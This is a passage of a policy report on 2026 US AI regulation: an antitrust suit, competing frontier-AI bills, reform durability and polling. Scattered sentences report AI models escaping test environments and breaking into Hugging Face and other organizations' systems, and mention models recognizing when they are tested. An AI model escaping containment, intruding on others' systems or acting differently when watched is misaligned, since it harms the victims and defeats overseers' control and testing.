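To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies had an agreement. Rivals may legally react similarly to the same events, and public posts praising an essay are weak evidence of a deal. Amodei's text also helps the defense, because he wrote that the government should first issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman's reply is more awkward for the defense because he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, although he could have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

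If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors may not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

The lawsuit shows why even sincere executives need the government's help. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but agreeing with them to slow down may violate antitrust law. Congress could solve this by requiring all of the companies to slow down or by exempting their safety talks, but Hawley, one of the senators most worried about AI, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. The White House accord commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards, but the president's signature alone doesn't protect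 those meetings from antitrust law.

### Testimony, capture or advertising

People explain these warnings in three ways. Some take them as honest testimony, which is especially believable when it hurts the speaker. Others think leading companies want rules that protect their lead, and still others see the warnings as a form of advertising. The explanations can overlap, but they predict different behavior.

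| Evidence | If the warnings are honest | If companies want protective rules | If the warnings are advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs accepted | Speakers give up money, jobs or sales | Companies accept costs that hurt rivals more | Speakers give up nothing important |
| Internal documents | Private fears match public ones | Plans to use rules against competitors | Calm in private, alarm in public |
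| Lobbying | Support for strict rules, even when they hurt the company | Support for rules that keep rivals behind | Opposition to any rule that slows sales |

Advertising is the weakest explanation for what employees said. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he attacked OpenAI too, although he still owns shares in it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence seems unlikely to help sell its products. Internal documents are also evidence against the advertising explanation. Altman expressed his fear to Musk in a private email before OpenAI had anything to sell. In September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who gave those warnings were not advertising, since they were warning their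 own managers. The executives who ignored them look worse, because their public concern apparently did not change what they did.

Anthropic's draft share prospectus is harder to interpret. Basu reports from a leak that it described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Critics can read this as the boast Richard Seymour described, that a technology so powerful must be worth a fortune. But securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and lawyers list every danger they can think of to prevent lawsuits, so the warning would probably be there whether or not anyone at Anthropic believed it.

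The charge that companies want protective rules is stronger, at least against Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. Whether a limit protects the leader depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test and a rival's scores 90. A ceiling of 110 would let the rival catch up, but a limit of 10 points a year would keep the rival 10 points behind for as long as both companies improve at the maximum rate. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage."

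This shows that Anthropic could profit from his plan, but not that profit is the motive. The same limit would also make sense to someone who feared that AI was improving too fast to control. Trump's objection contradicts the charge of regulatory capture, because he says the regulation the companies are requesting would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy."

Lobbying would be better evidence than essays, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It got California's SB 1047 weakened before giving the bill lukewarm support, then endorsed SB 53. A draft federal bill it circulated this autumn left out pacing. Its head of federal affairs attributed the omission to how new the idea was, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected that the company was putting business first. In November Amodei listed five principles for legislation,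 including pacing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. If Anthropic's lobbyists push for those two measures in 2027, and accept versions that let rivals catch up, the capture charge will be much harder to sustain.

The antitrust case could produce even better evidence. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages from all four companies about why their leaders wanted to slow down.

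None of this evidence can show that the warnings are correct. Coxon and Hubinger may be sincere and still wrong about the odds, especially if they formed their views among people who already agreed. Their observations deserve more weight than their forecasts. If an employee says that models recognize when they are being tested, for example, outsiders could check that claim if they had access.

### Why allies need insiders and distrust them

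Only people inside the companies see the strongest models before release, so the coalition for regulation depends on them for facts. Opponents also can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. But these insiders usually gained their expertise by spending years building the technology they warn about, in return for a salary and shares. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74% of Americans said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

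The distrust comes from several directions. Transformer reported that a former Biden official said Silicon Valley considers effective altruists nearly as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil." Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, replied to one of Amodei's posts about legislation that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass those laws.

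Even AI safety researchers have doubts. In the survey of 17 experts about the field's mistakes, Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives when the results keep matching those of a deliberate pursuit of power. Amodei partly agrees. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he listed AI companies themselves among the risks of AI.

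The September letter to the Senate suggests how the coalition can use insiders without trusting them too much, since it would not let companies or their employees set the standards. Insiders would still need to be free to speak, and current law gives them limited protection. California's SB 53 might not have covered Coxon, a pretraining researcher, if he had stayed and reported his concerns to the state, because managing risk was not his job.

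Embedded evaluators could become another source of testimony. They would see what employees see without owning shares in the company. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end an evaluator's access, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften criticism.

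## The 2026 federal bills and the dispute over state authority

Congress could require every company to let outsiders evaluate its frontier models. Between June and November 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic circulated five proposals for a national law on these models, but none had become law by early December. The groups that had defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws now had to say what they would accept. They disagreed mainly over how much state authority to give up in return for federal safety rules.

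### The Great American AI Act

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more members from each party joined them. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft's rules for frontier developers closely followed the laws of California and New York and the Illinois bill then awaiting signature. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

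*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives draft, proposed audits that went further than any state's. A large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and undergo a new audit every six months. Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but these verifiers would also judge whether the plan was good enough. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing body, the basis in statute that it lacked. For workers, it required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor."

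In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," meaning state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. But Roll Call reported that the draft would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Progressive critics had sought that kind of disclosure since 2023.

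The sponsors said states could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws don't clearly separate use from development. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, the company could argue that the law regulates development and therefore has no force until the three years are over. The clause left this question to the courts, which gave child-safety groups good reason to worry.

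### The campaign against Trahan's draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, began advertising against the deal before the text came out. Its ads in Massachusetts urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation." Its president, Brad Carson, who also co-founded the Public First super PAC network, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum.

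Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the draft, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The draft failed that test because it would have suspended state laws on subjects, such as training data, that have little to do with catastrophes.

Unions and consumer advocates objected too. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three Democrats had sponsored it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups also opposed it. The draft offered companies only three years of relief from state law and required permanent audits.

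### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, just after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying the break-in was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

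The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework; a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
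| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous review by a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The minimum requirements would fix the main weakness of California's SB 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak plan it wrote itself. FRONTIER also counts any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning of it.

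The tiers leave a gap because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would owe only the duties in the first row. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to those models.

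The verifiers would also apply a fairly permissive standard, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model worth $50 billion a year to its users would pass even if it had a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion a year. A nuclear regulator would not accept those odds for a plant just because its electricity was valuable.

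If the verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly penalize a company that declines the verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. Otherwise, unless the danger is great enough for an emergency order, the company mainly risks embarrassment, because it must publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

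The sponsors changed the preemption clause more than any other part. FRONTIER would override state rules only where they require AI developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits or report incidents in connection with catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, consumers, privacy and civil rights. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. A state could apparently even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because the clause does not list such bans.

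But FRONTIER drops the three-year limit and would permanently override a narrow range of state laws, whereas the June draft would have suspended a wide range until about 2029. The override would take effect immediately, although companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. In the meantime, California could no longer enforce its own framework requirement. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, which would require the bill's supporters to give up very little.

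### Who changed their minds

The revision won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. The group now called FRONTIER the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important issues.

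These last two comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments also from Trahan's office. The supporters it quotes are varied. The Alliance for a Better Future, the group of conservative family organizations, liked the emergency powers, while Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praised the bill as "light-touch." The collection includes no comments from unions.

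The unions had less to gain from FRONTIER than from the draft they had rejected. The new bill kept only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, so it dropped the notice of AI-related layoffs and the protection for whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could send the Under Secretary confidential reports of safety incidents, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee for doing so.

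### The Senate draft

In September senators from both parties were negotiating a bill of their own. Stan described three main elements, which Reuters had first reported: a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. FRONTIER mostly punishes companies for breaking procedures, such as filing a report late or refusing a verifier access. Under a duty of care, a company that followed every procedure could still lose in court if it ignored an obvious danger. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty.

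The senators disagreed on how far to go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a "rocky road ahead" but still considered theirs the bill most likely to lead to action that year. The twenty organizations that wrote to Senate leaders that month also opposed the override because they wanted a federal floor.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Safety advocates had expected the company to ask for more than Congress was offering. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than FRONTIER.

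The sharpest dispute was over how the government could stop a model. Anthropic's test is whether the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. FRONTIER uses the same figures. The two differ mainly in who decides and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary acts first:

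1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but not if the Secretary decides that the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing at the department, which must rule within 30 days. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest.
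3. To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must publish a full finding. This final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until then, courts may hear only constitutional objections.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model, and would have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," noted that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not issuing an order.

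The Hugging Face attack shows how much the difference between the bills matters. It injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it did $1 billion in damage. But neither bill would make the government wait for a disaster, so officials could argue that a model able to escape and break into another company might do far worse next time. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could suspend the model on that reasoning and defend the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to convince a judge, who would have no duty to trust the experts. Even the far larger attack that Dario Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months might not qualify under the draft, because a judge could well decide that a danger 6 months away is not imminent.

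The draft is also weak on evaluators, who would certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Bullock expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Companies would also choose their own verifiers under FRONTIER, so verifiers would have the same incentive. But a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe and it had not warned of the problem.

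Anthropic's preemption clause resembled FRONTIER's and had similar exceptions for child safety and other laws, but it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably be harder to get a court order against a frontier model under Anthropic's bill than under existing law. If he is right, the public would have less protection in an emergency than it has now.

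Hashim also credits the draft with some improvements over FRONTIER. It has good provisions on security at AI companies, and it addresses models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But because Commerce could not update the rules and states could no longer write their own, only Congress could respond to new dangers. It was strange for Anthropic to propose this, since its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to fully improve itself within the next year.

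### Anthropic's side of the argument

After the June license requirement and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, Anthropic had reasons to distrust the executive branch. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Department, which had restricted Mythos, shut down a model for up to 45 days with almost no court review. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to punish a company could seriously harm it in that time.

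FRONTIER guards against this by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must also explain each order to Congress within three days. However, the June restriction relied on export control law, and officials could still repeat it by saying they were worried about foreign access rather than catastrophe.

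Anthropic's fear was reasonable, but its remedy went too far. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. It would be better to let the Secretary act first and guarantee the company a hearing before a judge within days. That would limit the damage from an abusive order without leaving a dangerous model running during litigation.

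The leak put Anthropic "on the defensive," as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough," said Anthropic would revise it, and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The legislative principles Amodei published in November went further than the leaked draft. His proposed speed limits on self-improving AI would have to apply before a catastrophe is imminent, so a bill that included them would need to give the government much broader powers.

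### The SAFE AI Act outline

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, three House members proposed a law that would not override state rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers. Jacobs, a California Democrat, said it would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

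Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the sponsors, said it would bring in outside reviewers and let Utah and other states write their own safeguards. The sponsors had yet to publish a bill, however, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said they were still seeking advice on the text. The outline is easier to endorse than a bill because the sponsors have not yet had to define "serious" or "immediate."

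The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who audits | Who can stop a model, and on what showing | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Commerce Department, with advice from CAISI | Licensed verifiers, every six months | A court, if the developer violates the act | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers; other independent auditors for large ones | The Commerce Secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk; courts review final orders | Permanently overrides disclosure, audit and reporting rules on catastrophic risk |
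| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care in the statute; details under negotiation | Under negotiation | The federal government, if a model is unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | No agency | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides frontier safety laws and bars states from suspending models |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Federal government | Outside reviewers | Federal emergency authority, for a serious and immediate danger | Leaves states free to go further |

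### The central bargain

Four of the five proposals would give companies a single set of rules in exchange for federal protection of the public against catastrophes. People who want to reduce AI risk disagree about whether to accept such a deal or hold out for minimum federal standards that states can exceed.

Those who would accept the deal argue that the states would give up little, because none of the three state frontier laws lets a governor shut down a dangerous model. FRONTIER would keep most of what those laws do and add licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Leicht, who had worried about a movement tied to too many causes, called it "actually worth going for" because the government would quickly learn what happens inside the laboratories.

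They also point out that a law needs votes, and that the industry and many Republicans have little reason to support a bill without preemption, the concession they want most. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored FRONTIER, admitted that it was imperfect but said the country needed a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law." If dangerous models are a year or two away, a decent law now could do much more good than a better one in 2029.

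The other side expects better terms later, because companies become more willing to accept a federal deal as incidents, worried voters and state laws increase. Preemption would give up the pressure from state laws. It would also leave states little room to improve on each other's rules, as Illinois did when it added audits to what California had required. Federal rules may also go unenforced. The Under Secretary in FRONTIER would answer to a Commerce Secretary appointed by the president, and an official who disliked the law could license few verifiers and never issue an emergency order.

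Many unions and child-safety groups depend on state law. If an AI safety group gave up their protections in exchange for rules on frontier models, it would have trouble finding allies the next time Congress considered a ban on state AI laws.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an advocate rates the protection from existing state laws at 20 on a scale of 100, a federal law with preemption at 60 and a federal floor at 80. If refusing the deal leads to either the floor or no federal law, refusing is worthwhile only when the floor has more than a two-thirds chance (⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60). For someone who rates the state laws at 40, the threshold falls to one-half. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon should demand better odds than either, because waiting is itself dangerous.

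### How the two strategies fared

Rejecting the June draft worked well in the short run. Within seven weeks the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause, cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added emergency powers. The Hugging Face attack, which became public as they were finishing the bill, contributed to these changes along with the criticism. Trahan's office credits Public Knowledge's objections with helping to change the text. The group had opposed the draft while offering to work on it, and this approach probably did as much as the advertisements in Massachusetts.

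Safety groups also lost little by refusing the June text. It was a discussion draft, far from a vote, with opponents in industry, labor and both parties. Accepting it would have offended the groups' allies without producing a law.

FRONTIER largely removed the conflict of loyalties over child safety. It expressly protects state laws on harm to minors, including those on age checks and parental controls, and Anthropic's draft also made an exception for child safety. AI safety advocates could therefore support either bill without asking child-safety groups to give up such laws. FRONTIER also leaves states free to regulate how employers use AI, but unions had no particular reason to campaign for it because it offers workers nothing new and omits the layoff notice from June.

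Events in the fall gave less support to the idea that terms improve with time. The Senate draft included a duty of care, which was stronger than anything in FRONTIER, in exchange for a broader override of state law. Anthropic's draft followed a summer of incidents and warnings but was weaker than a bill from July. Its drafters retreated under criticism, which suggests that advocates have to defend good terms after winning them.

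The case for trading early didn't fare well either. FRONTIER had sponsors from both parties, respectable reviews and a much narrower preemption clause, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained in September. Bullock had warned in July that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift." Offering preemption was evidently not enough to get a quick vote, at least in an election year. Perhaps companies that already complied with three similar state laws saw no urgency in replacing them with stricter federal ones.

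The SAFE AI Act outline is the best evidence so far for those who waited, because its sponsors include a Republican and it would let the states keep their authority. Unpassed bills lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses and could write a federal floor into a new bill. That bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either the signature of a president who wants to override state AI laws or enough votes to override his veto. Supporters of a trade may therefore get another chance to negotiate one in 2027, with Democrats in a stronger position to set the terms.

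## What makes AI rules last

A federal AI law passed in 2027 could fail within a few years. Congress might repeal it, or its opponents might cut the budget of the agency that runs it, win exemptions or weaken it in court. Political science research on which laws survive such attacks suggests which AI rules are likely to last.

### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government purchasing for years after Congress adopted them. Kelman (2008) writes in *How to sustain reforms* that most of these reforms served the general public and had few powerful groups behind them. AI safety rules are similar, because they protect everyone a little and impose their costs on a few rich companies.

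Patashnik finds that reforms last when they change the politics around them, which can happen in three ways:

1. **Institutions:** the reform creates a body to run the new rules, or abolishes the one that could bring back the old ones.
2. **Constituencies:** organized groups gain something from the reform and will fight to keep it.
3. **Investments:** companies or consumers spend money on the assumption that the reform will continue, so ending it would cost them.

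Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978, a federal board decided which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge. Congress then lifted those controls, and it closed the board at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, low-fare competitors entered the market, and several older airlines went bankrupt. When passengers later complained about delays and fees, no agency was left to restore the old system, and the surviving airlines had spent heavily on networks that depended on choosing their own routes.

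The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had support from both parties, but it did not last. It cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for this by removing many tax breaks. The congressional committees that had granted the old breaks could still grant new ones, and no group benefited enough from a simpler tax code to organize in its defense. By 1993 Congress had raised the top rate to 39.6%, and it kept adding new breaks.

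Federal programs are most at risk in their first ten years. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cited research showing that a young federal program has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At that rate, 34% to 40% would do so within a decade. The research covered spending programs, whose recipients have a reason to defend them. AI rules hand out no money, so their risk may be higher. AI safety advocates who expect a catastrophe within ten years would need a law to work during this period.

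Researchers disagree about why laws persist. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) gives Patashnik's view that laws create groups who organize to protect them. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study based mainly on state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support. It argues that policies last because people stop paying attention after the vote, so nobody tries to reverse the result. If that is right, AI rules are at greater risk of repeal than most, because new models and escapes from test environments keep putting the subject back in the news.

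### Testing four AI rules

Patashnik's three conditions can serve as a rough test of whether an AI policy will last. The table applies them to Biden's executive order, California's transparency law, the audits in the proposed FRONTIER Act and the controls on chip exports to China. The ratings are judgments, and the one for FRONTIER assumes the act passes.

| Rule | Institution | Group with a stake | Investment | Likely durability |
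|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | A testing institute with no basis in statute | AI safety researchers | Little beyond test reports | Low; Trump revoked it, though the institute survived |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Existing state offices | AI safety groups; developers who want states' laws to match | Safety frameworks and reporting systems | High within California, low if Congress preempts it |
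| FRONTIER Act audits (proposed) | A new office in the Commerce Department | Licensed verifiers, who would earn fees | Audit staff and companies' internal controls | Low at first, higher once verifiers are in business |
| Chip export controls (since 2022) | An established licensing office | China hawks in both parties, opposed by Nvidia | Mostly in China, where companies are developing substitutes | High for the policy, low for any particular limit |

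Of the four, the audits would come closest to creating their own defenders, since a verifier that had hired a hundred engineers would lobby against repeal. But an audit system could last and still be weak, because verifiers have a reason to go easy on the companies that hire them.

Export controls show that a rule can weaken without anyone repealing it. The licensing system has survived two presidents, but Trump used it to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. China's investment in its own chips may protect what remains of the controls, because Nvidia has less to gain from ending them if its former customers have found other suppliers.

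The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, eroded in a similar way. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the law survived but lost its requirement to buy insurance, its tax on expensive health plans and its board for controlling costs. The popular ban on charging sick people more remained. An AI law could erode the same way. Companies might still publish safety frameworks after Congress had removed the audits and emergency powers that burdened them most.

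Patashnik also thinks laws are more likely to last when people can see how they benefit from them. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how President Lyndon Johnson counted on older Americans to defend Medicare, the health program that covers them. AI safety rules have no such beneficiaries, because nobody notices a catastrophe that a rule prevented. Patashnik sees the same difficulty with public health rules that reduce the spread of disease.

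Opponents of regulation reasonably object to making AI rules hard to undo. A computing threshold or testing method may be out of date within two years, and a group that profits from it will defend it anyway. One answer is to make the institution that oversees the rules permanent and let it revise the details, as New York's RAISE Act does.

### What the public wants

Large majorities in both parties favor regulating AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026. In it, 86% favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% were opposed. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

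The question mentioned slower development but not China. In the same survey, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Respondents were not asked to choose between the two goals.

The next table compares the parties. Only the survey of local officials and the Annenberg survey show change over time, because each repeated a question, while the others used different wording.

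| Survey | Sample | View measured | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2022 | 524 officials | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Local officials, 2023 | 504 officials | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
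| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | 5,154 adults | AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides the earliest figures, from surveys of elected county, city and township officials before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, which halved the gap between them. Officials from the two parties already agreed more about what AI would do than about policy. Local officials are not typical voters, so these figures show how partisans can move but are not a starting point for the later polls.

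The 2026 polls do not show the parties moving apart on regulation. The party gap on regulation barely changed between the two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same months, opposition to local data centers grew in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that the parties clearly differed on the pace of AI, but that similar shares of each called keeping AI under human control an important priority.

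Attitudes toward AI itself have become tied to party in a new way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The most likely explanation is that people trust AI more when their own party is in the White House. The survey used an online panel instead of a random sample, so the direction of the reversal is more certain than its size.

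In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to prefer state leadership. These results help supporters of a national law, but the question did not mention canceling state protections, which is what the governors and child-safety groups objected to in 2025.

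### How much AI counts at the ballot box

Voters can favor stricter AI rules and still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as the cost of living. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But 16% had no opinion on which party would do better on AI, compared with 4% to 6% for each of six other issues. This suggests that many voters had not yet connected AI with either party.

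*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders of a new House caucus cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue. This suggests real interest, but voters can call any number of issues major. The super PACs, which had a financial stake in judging what sways voters, left AI out of many of their advertisements.

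Democrats seem to have gained an advantage on AI during 2026. In April Fox News (2026) found voters favored them over Republicans by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. By September Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* called their advantage significant, and Quinnipiac put it at 42% to 29%. In AP-NORC's poll that month, however, only 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. The Democratic lead may therefore be shallow, although AP-NORC surveyed all adults instead of registered voters, and the wording of the answers probably also affected the results.

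Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that public opinion when a law passes is a poor guide to the law's future, because people have not yet seen how it works. He thinks organized groups matter more, since they read the details and keep lobbying after others lose interest. In AI politics, the companies are better placed to do that than the 86%.

### New bodies in Congress

Members of Congress are also creating or proposing their own bodies to deal with AI. On November 19, Representatives George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican) and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides's office wrote in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) that the caucus will endorse bipartisan bills, have experts brief members after AI incidents, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part.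 The founders cited the Hugging Face attack and three incidents in which Anthropic's models escaped tests and broke into other organizations' systems.

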